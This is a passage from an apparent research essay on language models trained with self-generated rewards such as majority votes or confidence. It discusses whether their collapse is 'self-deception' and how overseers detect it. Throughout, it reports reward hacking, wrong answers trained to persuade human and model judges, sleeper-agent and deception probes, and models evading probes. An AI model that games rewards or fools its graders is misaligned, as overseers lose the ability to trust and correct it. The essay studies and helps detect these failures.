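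The third condition is the hardest to apply to a model. The husband wants one particular thing to be true, but a majority vote rewards whichever answer is most common. The reward doesn't depend on whether the coat costs 96 euros or 100. A model trained with a reward also doesn't necessarily want that reward when it later answers a question.

A looser standard depends only on what purpose the false belief serves. Some philosophers explain the bias by, for example, its role in reducing anxiety, without assuming any intention. By this standard, a reward could take the place of a motive if it made a model handle evidence badly because doing so raised the score. Kunda's experiment suggests testing this by training two copies of a model on the same questions with different rewards and comparing how they treat the same evidence.

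"Belief" is also hard to apply. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that what a language model appears to believe changes easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as a role to play. On one view, a belief requires an internal structure that reflects the proposition believed. A single written answer is poor evidence of that structure.

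### Confident error

Training a model on its own votes or confidence can leave it certain of wrong answers. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) describes runs in which the self-certainty of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose while their accuracy on MATH fell to zero.

The reward does seem to cause the error. *When Self-Belief Misleads* found that majority-vote labels became steadily less accurate before performance fell sharply. When the researchers removed the wrong labels from training, performance stabilised. But this doesn't show that the models contained the right answers while giving wrong ones, so it doesn't support the traditional account of self-deception.

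Mele's account doesn't require that contrary knowledge, but it does require biased treatment of evidence. On the coat question, the numbers given put the price at 96 euros, so a model that answers 100 has gone against its evidence, as it would with any arithmetic mistake. *Self-Deception* (Van Leeuwen, 2013) explains that the point of calling someone self-deceived is to say that the false belief comes from more than stupidity or lack of information, and nobody has shown this about the model's answer.

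*On the "Tension" Inherent in Self-Deception* (Lynch, 2012) gives the account closest to this case, describing self-deception as having an unwarranted degree of conviction. If a model answers 100 euros in 75 percent of its attempts before training and in all of them afterwards, it has become more certain without learning anything new about the coat. Miscalibration, a mismatch between confidence and accuracy, is a better name because it doesn't assume a motive. This name also needs care, because the share of attempts measures how likely the model is to write an answer, which may differ from how strongly it represents that answer as true.

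### One answer to everything

The model that ended every reply with a boxed 1 is further from self-deception, because its answer stayed the same whatever the question said. A belief about the price of a coat should depend at least somewhat on the coat, even if the person reasons badly. The husband in Mele's example may decide that his wife would hide a real affair, so her public meetings with another man must be innocent. He interprets the evidence badly, but his belief still depends on it.

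Degenerate optimisation describes this case well, since nothing about it requires a belief that every answer is 1.

### A judge that could have known better

The judge in Zhou's experiment seems a stronger candidate for self-deception, because it solved most problems on its own yet accepted wrong solutions to them. But a judge that can work out an answer may not represent that answer while giving a verdict.

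*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses an earlier study of deception that compared a model's original answer with its later answer to an easier question. The paper points out that the later answer shows what the model favours once it has the easier question, not what it believed when it gave the original answer. Similarly, a judge's independent solution doesn't show what the judge believed when it gave its earlier verdict.

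Another reason not to call this self-deception is that training made the wrong answers more convincing even to a frozen copy of the judge. The reward changed how the model wrote answers, while self-deception would require a change in how it judged them. Persuasion is therefore the better name, even though the same model did both.

The answers did deceive the judge in a weak sense. Mele notes that people can deceive others without knowing the truth, and describes telling his son that some keys were on a desk because he wrongly thought they were. The model could likewise mislead its judge without representing the correct answer, either when answering or when judging.

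### The right working and the answer 0

The most puzzling case is in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using a vote among 16 attempts as the reward. Performance improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps. The paper includes two replies from step 846.

Two replies reach the correct answer in their working but give 0 as the final answer. Both earn the full reward because all attempts at each question give the same final answer. One question is how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water so that sucrose makes up a fraction 0.0348 of the molecules. The working multiplies 0.2 moles of sucrose by 342 grams per mole and correctly gets 68.4 grams. The other question is the maximum speed of a wheel turned by a torque $\tau_0$ against a resistance of $k$ times its speed. The working correctly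 finds that the two balance at a speed of $\tau_0/k$.

The working and the final answer could disagree because the reward depends on a vote that ignores the working. A reply that ends in 0 earns the same reward even if it reasons correctly first. Rahman and colleagues call reasoning faithful when it contains what is needed to justify the final answer and is consistent with that answer. Neither reply is faithful by that definition.

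This case comes closer to the traditional account because the right answer appears in the text and the reward probably caused the wrong one, but there is no evidence of a false belief. The model doesn't conclude in either working that the mass of sucrose or the speed of the wheel is zero, and a learned habit of putting 0 in the answer box would explain both replies. Asking for the total weight of the solution would help show whether the model holds a false belief. If it treated the sucrose as weighing 68.4 grams, it should say 168.4, and if it treated the sucrose as weighing nothing, it should say 100. The question would have to avoid the usual answer box, where the model might write 0 out of habit.

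Some philosophers drop the requirement that self-deceivers hold a false belief. On their accounts, self-deceivers believe the unwelcome truth but sincerely state the opposite, pretend that the opposite is true, or wrongly think that they believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that people who merely say or pretend something false hardly seem deceived. That objection is especially strong here, since anyone can read the right answer a few lines above the wrong one. Degenerate optimisation still best describes the cause, and the result is a split between the model's reasoning and its reported answer.

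A similar split between a model's reasoning and its answer can appear without this kind of training. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked Qwen3-32B questions and then challenged its answers eight times without giving new evidence. When the model first switched from a right answer to a wrong one on general-knowledge questions, its reasoning still reached the right answer 51 percent of the time. With reasoning mode turned off, the figure was 13 percent.

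They also measured the probabilities of the answer letters just before the model wrote one. The correct letter was the most likely in 84 percent of the split cases, and its probability averaged 0.82 across all of them. Li and colleagues infer that something later in the process overrides the reasoning. But chance may explain some cases, because a model that samples from such probabilities will sometimes write a less likely letter. The same measurement on the science questions would show whether 0 came up by chance, though that is hard to believe when every attempt gives 0.

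Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's abilities and safety, describes a case that includes evidence from inside the model. The correct answer to a geometry problem was 24, but training had wrongly rewarded 48. The model repeatedly calculated 24 but kept writing 48, at one point adding, "I keep writing 48 by accident." Its final answer was 48.

Anthropic traced that answer to an internal feature associated with saying "48", which was already active while the model processed the problem. A tool that translates activations into text also produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48". This supports the company's explanation that a memorised answer conflicted with correct reasoning. But this is a single transcript, and the wrong label came from outside the model. The conflict was also in the open, whereas in the traditional picture of self-deception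 the person is unaware of one of the two beliefs.

### What evidence would settle it

To show that a self-graded model represents the truth while reporting something else, researchers would need to examine its activations on the same questions before and after training. They could use a probe to try to read the right answer from the activations before it appears in the model's working, since finding it afterwards would show little. They would then have to change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changed with it.

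Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, shows how such measurements can distinguish networks that haven't learned to represent a hidden state from networks that represent it but still act badly. Small networks had to control a system whose hidden state was, for example, whether the number of 1s so far was even. Allchin knew the true state at every step, so a probe could separate the two failures, which the reward alone couldn't do.

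*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports the closest result in a language model. Over 2,400 steps of training with a reward for code, an OLMo 3 model became worse at recalling information from its prompt, but a probe's ability to find that information showed no trend. This was a single run, and the reward came from outside the model. No published study seems to have made such measurements before and after training on a model's own votes, confidence or verdicts.

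The same work found that a model can appear to have hidden knowledge when it has simply ranked the right answer second. When models gave the wrong value for a variable in a Python program, a probe could sometimes recover the right one. But the probe never did better than the models' own output probabilities, and the value it recovered was often the one they gave the second-highest probability.

If a probe doesn't find the truth inside a model, that is weak evidence that the truth is absent. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments in which internal signals could steer a model's answer in 5 of 72 cases where three decoding methods had all failed to find it.

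Finding the right answer in a model's activations with a probe doesn't prove that the model believes it either. Psychologists have faced a similar problem. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackheim played people recordings of voices and measured their skin responses. Some denied that a voice was their own but still reacted as people do when they recognise themselves, which Gur and Sackheim took as evidence of two contradictory beliefs. Mele objects that it may take less for the body to react to a familiar voice than for a person to form a belief. Likewise, activations that carry the right answer could influence the model's behaviour too little to count as a belief.

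Mele's account requires evidence of biased reasoning rather than of a hidden true belief. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions. Models sometimes switched to the hinted answer and justified it without mentioning the hint. A probe applied before the model wrote any reasoning predicted this about as accurately as a monitor that read all of the reasoning. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that reinforcement learning can produce motivated reasoning when a later instruction conflicts with what training rewarded. So a reward can bias reasoning in roughly the way Mele's looser standard requires, but these experiments didn't test models that had graded themselves.

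### What the word adds and hides

The term "self-deception" does raise the useful possibility that a model giving a wrong answer may still contain the information needed for the right one. In the sucrose example, a reader can recover the right answer, 68.4 grams, from the model's working. Doing this automatically is harder. When Li and colleagues made the model's answer match the conclusion of its reasoning, accuracy fell on both sets of multiple-choice questions, because the reasoning also contained the wrong option that the user had suggested.

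The term "self-deception" also suggests motive and blame. *Real ascriptions of self-deception are fallible moral judgments* (1997), a reply to Mele, argues that calling a real person self-deceived requires large inferences and is ultimately a moral judgment. Using the term for a model can draw attention to what the model supposedly wanted to believe and away from its developers' choice of a reward that is as high for 0 as for 68.4.

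## How each failure is detected

A developer who suspects that a model is exploiting its reward can start with the training record, which takes almost no effort to keep. Reading the model's activations is more work, and checking its answers against the truth requires labels, which self-grading was meant to make unnecessary.

Reading a few replies is enough to detect the failure once a model answers every question with a boxed 1 or repeats itself until it runs out of space. Before that, the model often goes through a stage of confident error that is harder to notice. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model settled on a wrong answer to 35, yet its replies would look normal and its reward would be perfect.

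### Numbers that training produces anyway

The majority share is the fraction of attempts that give the most common answer, or 75 percent for the coat question. When votes are the reward, the average majority share is the average reward, so a high value mainly shows that the optimiser is working. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared two runs on a 2024 competition exam, one rewarded by votes and one by true answers. The share rose much faster with votes. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125, soon after the share reached its ceiling. A fast rise therefore shows that the attempts at each question are converging on one answer, but not whether that answer is right.

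Falling entropy is also an ambiguous sign of reward hacking, because entropy falls when a model learns to solve a problem too. He et al. found that it fell faster when the reward came from a majority vote among the model's own answers than when it came from the true answers. High entropy doesn't rule out a failure either. When they used self-certainty as the reward and sampled at a high temperature, entropy stayed high throughout training, but accuracy was lower than at a moderate temperature.

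Answer length reveals tricks with individual tokens, since some confidence rewards favour ever shorter replies and others favour repetition. The truncation rate, the share of replies that hit the length limit, is easy to log, but it can also rise for harmless reasons. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on solutions from a stronger model. It picked up that model's wordy style, and its truncation rate rose from 16.5 to 65.3 percent in one round. Replies cut off before a final answer counted as wrong, so this training appeared to destroy more abilities than any other method in the study. On a competition exam with a length limit four times as long, the same kind of training raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points.

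When the model trained by Shafayat and colleagues began to answer 1 to everything, its KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far training had moved it, rose sharply. A sudden jump like this is easy to spot, but there is no obvious safe level of divergence. One collapsing run by He and colleagues drifted only about twice as far as a stable one.

Counting the different majority answers across questions can help distinguish a model that has settled on a separate answer for each question from one that gives the same answer to all of them, which majority share can't do. Suppose 32 questions have 32 different correct answers. If the model has settled on a separate answer for each, the 32 majority answers will probably include many different values, even if some are wrong. If the model always answers "1", they will include only one value. Yang, Xia and colleagues count the different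 answers to each question separately, and that count would be one per question in both cases.

The count across questions is less informative for multiple-choice tests, because many questions share a correct letter. It may also stop working if developers base rewards on it, as happened with Ding's small network.

### Votes that stop changing

The flip rate is meant to give a warning during the quiet stage. For question $i$ at step $t$, it is the fraction of the last $W$ steps at which the majority answer changed:

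$$\text{FR}_i^t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\,s}\neq \hat y_i^{\,s-1}\big]$$

Here $\hat y_i^{\,s}$ is the majority answer at step $s$. Suppose the majority answer to a question like the coat one goes 96, 100, 96, 100 and then stays at 100. With $W = 4$, the flip rate is 0.75 after the fifth step and 0 after the eighth.

In the runs described in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, the flip rate typically rose early, while right and wrong answers were still competing, and fell before pass@1 visibly dropped. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH500, the correct answer made up 41.1 percent of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3 percent after the rate fell. These figures are evidently for questions the model eventually got wrong, because its overall pass@1 finished at 52.1 percent.

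Pass@1 rose from 43.9 percent even though the model became less accurate on 53.8 percent of the questions. A stronger model, Qwen3-4B, became less accurate on only 0.8 percent of the questions, largely because it could already solve most of them before training.

The flip rate falls in the same way whether the right or the wrong answer wins. Swapping 96 and 100 in the example leaves every other number unchanged. The flip rate also doesn't help detect a wrong answer that leads from the start. On the original coat question, where 75 percent of attempts answer 100, the winner of a vote among 64 attempts would almost never change.

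The researchers developed a training method based on the flip rate. It gives less weight to questions whose votes keep changing, and a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. It often skips questions that were once contested but now look settled. It also slightly reduces the weight of questions that were never contested, which include both easy questions the model answers correctly and questions it consistently gets wrong.

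On the Llama model, the method cut the share of questions that got worse from 60.2 to 28.0 percent and raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24.1 to 29.2 percent. A rival method that weights votes by the model's confidence reached 29.6 percent, so the accuracy gain is weak evidence that the flip rate in particular helps.

### A collapse point that needs labels

He et al. propose marking the end of the process with the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent. Reward accuracy is the share of attempts that get the reward they deserve. To compare base models, they train each one on votes with aggressive settings and count the steps until it collapses. Seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers. The seven tests together used less than a fifth of the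 tokens that ordinary training would have used.

He and colleagues also say that the test requires no true answers. That is correct for the training but not for the measurement. With $M$ questions and $N$ attempts at each, they define

$$\text{reward accuracy} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[r_{\text{vote}}(y_{ij}) = r_{\text{true}}(y_{ij})\big]$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is 1 if attempt $y_{ij}$ matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. A developer without known answers can train the model until it collapses but can't calculate when reward accuracy passed 1 percent.

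The threshold also makes this signal appear very late. Attempts that give an unpopular wrong answer still correctly earn 0, so reward accuracy can fall below 1 percent only if the majority is right on fewer than one question in 100 and hardly any attempts give other wrong answers. A model that answers 1 to everything meets both conditions, but a model that is confidently wrong on a third of its questions stays far above the threshold.

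A version without labels might look for the step where votes become unanimous and different questions start to get the same answer. In the experiments by He and colleagues, votes in the small Qwen2.5 base model were unanimous by step 180, and its reward accuracy was near zero by step 200. Unanimity alone wouldn't be enough, since the model they trained on 32 problems also became nearly unanimous but stayed accurate. This suggestion would need testing on many models.

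### Good votes just before a collapse

*Phantom Gains* describes a case in which the votes were misleading. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in rounds of 256 problems, using a vote among eight attempts as the reward. After each round, they tested it on 60 problems from two recent competition exams. They ran this three times with the same problems in the same order, changing only the random seed. Before training, the model got about 18 percent of the exam attempts right, and about 4 percent of its replies hit the length limit.

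| Run | Round | Majority answers that were correct | Majority share | Exam replies truncated after the round | Exam accuracy after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 77.0% | 78% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| A | 2 | 73.7% | 77% | 24.3% | 6.4% |
| A | 3 | 49.8% | 58% | 76.4% | 19.2% |
| B | 1 | 77.5% | 78% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| C | 1 | 77.9% | 78% | 47.1% | 29.5% |
| C | 2 | 85.1% | 86% | 95.6% | 9.0% |

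All three models ended up repeating themselves until most or all of their replies hit the length limit. In run A, the votes became less accurate and less unanimous, as a developer might expect. In run C, they became more accurate and more unanimous while the share of truncated replies rose from 47 to 96 percent. Checking the votes against true answers would therefore have added to the impression that run C was going well.

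The timing matters here. The votes in each round evidently came from the model as it was before that round's update, because run B's model could produce a majority answer to only 34 of 256 problems in the round after it collapsed. So the good votes in run C came from a model that was already failing to finish almost half of its exam replies, and they gave no warning that the next update would ruin it. (Of run B's 34 majority answers, 85.3 percent were correct, probably because only easy problems still produced answers.)

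Truncation was the better warning sign, and measuring it requires no labels. But it didn't reliably track accuracy. In the second round of run A, accuracy fell from 20.8 to 6.4 percent while truncation rose by only 6 points.

The result from Xu and colleagues shows that healthy votes aren't enough reason to continue training, but they don't conclude that voting always leads to collapse. The same method stayed stable on easier problems with a shorter limit, and they didn't test whether a smaller learning rate would have prevented the collapse.

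### Looking inside the model

A detector that uses the model's activations might catch errors that a reader can't see in the output. Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance of ranking a randomly chosen bad output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, which is 50 percent for guessing.

In their 2024 study of human raters, Wen and colleagues started from a probe that had reached 99.3 percent on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared. The original probe was built from just two labelled examples, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes" and by "no". The difference between the model's activations on the two examples gave the direction for scoring programs.

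Wen and colleagues added a small neural network and searched over its settings and the model's layers. Their version also worked well on the sleeper agent, but even its best score on the incorrect programs their own model had learned to write during training was little better than guessing.

One possible reason is that the model's activations contained less for the probe to detect. A model fine-tuned to sabotage programs on cue has two modes of behaviour, and its activations can differ between them, but a model that has learned to write programs that pass a rater's few tests may have no separate internal state for the incorrect ones. However, the probe's examples concerned helpfulness, not programs, so a different probe might have done better.

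In much of the work since then, researchers have also induced the behaviour they try to detect. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe built on one family of small models works on other families, but the researchers had instructed the models to lie. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tests a monitor on models whose fine-tuning data contained between 5 and 90 percent examples of reward hacking. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trains probes on spontaneous deception and tests them on instructed deception, and vice versa. It also reports that success at detecting deception does not always come with success at controlling it.

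*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that deception probes would catch the errors of a self-graded model. Its researchers built probes for 16 types of deception, but only 8 of the probes were among the three best at detecting their own type. The researchers suspect that the probes partly respond to a general intent to deceive. A model that has become sure of a wrong answer through voting may not have that intent.

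Probes aimed at reward hacking itself look more promising. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) derived a direction from the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of examples. This direction readily identified reward hacking, and directions from coding tasks also helped reduce hacking in ordinary language tasks. The paper leaves tests on models trained to evade probes for future work.

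A probe that works at first can become useless during training. In early experiments for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), simple probes were very sensitive to reply length, and the model easily evaded them as its replies grew longer. A probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily worked better. Reply length is also one of the first things to change under several confidence rewards, so a probe for self-graded models would also need to be robust to length.

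To train a probe that detects wrong answers, and not just lies, someone still has to supply examples labeled right or wrong.

### Comparing the grade with the truth

Wen and colleagues could detect the persuasive errors they measured only because they knew the right answers. Simpler checks on human raters are likely to fail. A developer who reads a few outputs also has limited time and may approve the same errors. Asking raters how sure they are doesn't solve the problem, because after the model was trained, they more often marked wrong arguments as correct with complete confidence. A second rater may not help much either, because 71 to 90 percent of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes on the trained model's output.

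Random checks are even weaker against targeted manipulation. If 2 percent of users are gameable, a sample of 20 conversations has about a two in three chance of including none of theirs, and a sample of 100 still has a 13 percent chance. A developer would have to compare the model's behaviour across groups of users, which requires guessing which groups matter.

Researchers can check a model judge by comparing its pass rate with accuracy on questions that have known answers. A hundred labelled questions would give each figure to within about 10 points, which is enough to notice a gap as large as the one in Zhou's experiment. Detecting a slow decline takes many more labelled questions, since measuring accuracy to within 2 points could require about 2,400.

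Accuracy can also rise while the model gets worse at some problems. When Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B imitate its own majority-vote solutions, its accuracy on 1,163 problems of medium difficulty rose from 55 to 59 percent. The model went from solving 145 of these problems less than half the time to solving them more than half the time, but the reverse happened on 88.

Some apparent losses are only noise, so Xu and colleagues also tested a frozen copy of the original model repeatedly. With 128 attempts per problem and the same number of tests, it typically appeared to lose 8 problems. With a single attempt per problem, noise can obscure real changes. On 200 MATH500 problems, the frozen model seemed to lose 9 and learn 6 between two tests.

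Many open-ended questions have no known answer, so researchers often have to use a stronger judge's grades as the reference. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, both used physician-written rubrics to grade Qwen3-8B's answers to a separate set of questions. They didn't use the stronger judge for the reward because it costs 20 times as much per token.

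Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 percent, while the model earned an average of 95 to 98 percent of the available reward on its training questions.

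Yang, Guo and colleagues infer reward hacking when the two scores move in opposite directions. They ignore the size of the gap between the scores because one judge may simply be stricter.

The gap between a judge's pass rate and the model's accuracy can grow even when wrong answers are no more convincing than before. If a judge accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones, a fall in accuracy from 30 to 20 percent lowers its pass rate from 65 to 60 percent, so the gap grows from 35 to 40 points. As long as the judge is better than chance and its error rates stay fixed, its pass rate moves in the same direction as accuracy. If the pass rate of such a judge rises while accuracy falls, its error rates have changed.

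With two judges and no known answers, the stronger judge's errors may be the ones that have changed. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and also examined the responses. Late in training, the responses were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which suggests that the stronger judge was right. The training judge also often gave credit that the stronger judge refused, while the reverse happened on at most 3.1 percent of criteria. Rewarding a random subset of the criteria at each step, the "dropout" in the paper's title, usually reduced the late decline but didn't eliminate it.

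A stronger judge can still miss the same errors as a weaker one, as the larger Qwen3-14B did in Zhou's experiment. If both judges use the same rubric, neither will penalise faults that the rubric leaves out, such as the loss of accuracy and concision that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

To check whether coherence labelling follows the truth or popular belief, a developer needs true answers to claims that most people get wrong. Labels that follow popular belief will look excellent on a random sample, because popular belief is usually right. A few dozen such answers could be enough, but only for misconceptions that somebody already knows about.

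The table lists the cheapest useful sign of each failure.

| Failure | Cheapest visible sign | What the sign misses | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question settles on a wrong majority answer | Flip rate falls after a period of change | Whether the right answer won; errors that led from the start | Some, to tell right from wrong |
| The same answer to every question | Few different answers across questions | The confident errors that come earlier | None |
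| Shrinking or repetitive replies | Sudden change in length or truncation | Whether only the style has changed | None to notice it, some to judge the harm |
| Errors that persuade human raters | Approval rises but accuracy on a checked sample doesn't | Errors outside the sample | Careful verdicts without a tight time limit |
| Manipulation of a few users | Different behaviour towards different groups | Groups that nobody thought to compare | Careful verdicts for each group |
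| Errors that persuade a model judge | Pass rate rises but accuracy on a checked sample doesn't | Small or slow declines | About 100 for large changes |
| Exploited rubric | Training judge's score rises while a stronger judge's falls | Errors that fool both judges; faults outside the rubric | None, but a stronger judge |
| Coherent labels that follow popular belief | Errors on known misconceptions | Misconceptions that nobody has recognised | A few dozen, carefully chosen |

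## What happens to each failure as training scales

A warning sign only helps if it appears early enough to act on, which depends on how quickly the failure grows as training scales up. Developers can scale training by running it for longer, adding more unlabelled questions, starting from a stronger model or moving to tasks that people can't check. A reward that works under one of these changes may fail under another.

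### Longer training

Researchers first measured the effect of longer training using rewards that imitate people's judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked how hard a language model can optimise against a reward model before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to predict its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the smaller models.

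At first, both scores rose. Then the large model's score, which represented the truth, began to fall while the smaller model's score kept rising. The simplest method they tested was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. Here the true gain followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, $\alpha$ reflects the initial benefit and $\beta$ the harm from optimising too hard. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. At a $d$ of 5 it would be back to zero. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the brackets, and both the gain and the decline take more divergence to appear.

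*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from comparisons without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization.

Training on votes or confidence scores also improves performance at first and worsens it later, but these rewards change with the model, while the reward models in these experiments stayed fixed. In long runs by Rahman and colleagues, self-certainty eventually ruined performance in every setting, and voting helped only models specialised in mathematics. Penalising drift did little for either kind of reward. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early, and in a voting run by He and colleagues, the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

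Training with rewards from a separate model can also collapse suddenly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model kept exploiting this, and training collapsed.

Gao and colleagues' curves show when a language model's answers stop getting good scores from another model. No people judged the answers, so the curves can't show whether people become easier to fool as training continues.

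### More data

Collecting more human ratings gives the reward model more comparisons to learn from. Gao and colleagues found that reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that point, more comparisons raised true quality and reduced over-optimisation.

The returns diminish quickly, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement that comparisons can support:

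$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and provide no information about the others. At best, the model can pick the best relevant answer among those compared, and the best of many random draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. If $p$ is 1 and $K$ is large, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9σ, and a million allow up to 5.4σ.

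The formula also suggests how far to train. If $K$ is much smaller than the logarithm, the developer wastes some of the data, and if $K$ is much larger, the extra optimisation can only exploit the reward model's mistakes. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people, the predicted shape accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

The theory allows for noisy labels but assumes that they favour the better answer on average. Raters who share a preference for agreeable answers break that assumption, and the reward model would learn that preference more precisely from more of their comparisons.

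Adding unlabelled questions gives a self-graded model no information about which of its answers are right. With the number of training steps fixed, He and colleagues also found small sets of questions safer than large ones. They then trained once through each of four collections, ranging from 8,000 to 56,000 problems, and saw clear reward hacking only on the two largest. This comparison is less informative because the largest collection also took seven times as many training steps as the smallest.

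Using more computation on each vote made training less stable. With 32 attempts per question, training collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. A larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, but that also makes training settle on it sooner.

### Stronger models

He et al. found that smaller models trained with voting lasted longer before failing. Qwen3-1.7B outlasted Qwen3-4B, and a 3B Llama-based model outlasted its 8B counterpart by about 40 steps. They suggest that larger models are more sensitive to errors in the reward. Larger models may also learn faster, including from a bad reward.

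Larger models aren't always better prepared, though. Models from the newer Qwen3 family were more stable than those from Qwen2.5, and extra math training usually delayed collapse. Rahman and colleagues tested preparation directly on Llama-3.2-3B, which had failed under voting. They trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on about 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. After that, voting improved its accuracy. When they kept only the final solutions and left out the reasoning, voting didn't help. But they had selected the worked examples for correct final answers, so this preparation relied on the kind of labels that self-grading is supposed to avoid.

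Results from *When Self-Belief Misleads* suggest that voting may fall further behind true labels as models grow. For Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, voting produced 70, 66 and 58 percent of the improvement that true labels did. Three models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

When a model grades its own answers, its grading improves along with its answers. A model can overstate its performance only on questions it gets wrong, so a stronger model also has fewer chances to do this on any given set of questions. However, developers tend to move on to harder questions, which give the model more chances again.

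Human raters don't improve each time a developer releases a stronger model, and it is unclear what happens when the model being trained gets larger but its grader stays the same. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that true quality peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting model for both sizes. The gap between the grader's score and true quality was also nearly the same.

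Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) got a different result for stories in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They used a separate four-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, and measured quality with a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. Story quality peaked around step 130 for a writing model with eight billion parameters, and around step 320 for one with four billion. Two smaller writing models were still near their peaks when the recorded run ended at about step 460. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger writing models did better and the early decline didn't appear.

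The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but training with them produced a worse writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. A small follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive. Still, a judge's score on a fixed test seems a poor guide to how well it will hold up once a model optimises against it.

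Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the model whose writing they judged. A model that judges itself is the same size as its judge, so its developers would have to bring in a bigger model to get this advantage.

Coherence labelling improves with stronger models, at least on TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues found that its labels did somewhat worse than true labels with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and about as well with a 70-billion-parameter one. They also tried the method on Claude 4 Sonnet. Most of the evidence about other rewards comes from much smaller models. The voting experiments used models of up to 14 billion parameters, Zhou's self-judging experiments up to 12 billion, and the study of simulated users up to 27 billion. The 2024 study of human raters used models with about seven billion.

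### Tasks that people cannot check

Human ratings are least reliable on tasks that people can't do themselves. When people judged which of two blog posts a man wrote, their labels for the training examples were perfectly consistent but only 53.8 percent accurate, so a reward model trained on them would mostly learn guesses. Coherence labelling did far better because the pretrained model could already recognise the relevant differences in writing.

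If neither the model nor human raters know the answer, both self-grading and human grading are unreliable. Voting makes the model's most common guess more common, a judge can reward a convincing argument for that guess, and labels chosen for coherence may match whatever people usually say about the subject.

Creative writing is hard to check for a different reason, since it has no correct answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains models through pairwise comparisons, without human preference data or a stronger teacher. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5 percent of the time, and the gains grew with model size. This is good evidence that the stories improved, because being liked is a large part of a story's purpose. The same result would be weaker evidence for medical advice, since people might prefer an answer that was merely persuasive.

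### Whether an exploit spreads

A model that learns to exploit one reward could also start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Some exploits do spread across questions. For example, the model trained on its own votes learned to answer every prompt with a boxed 1.

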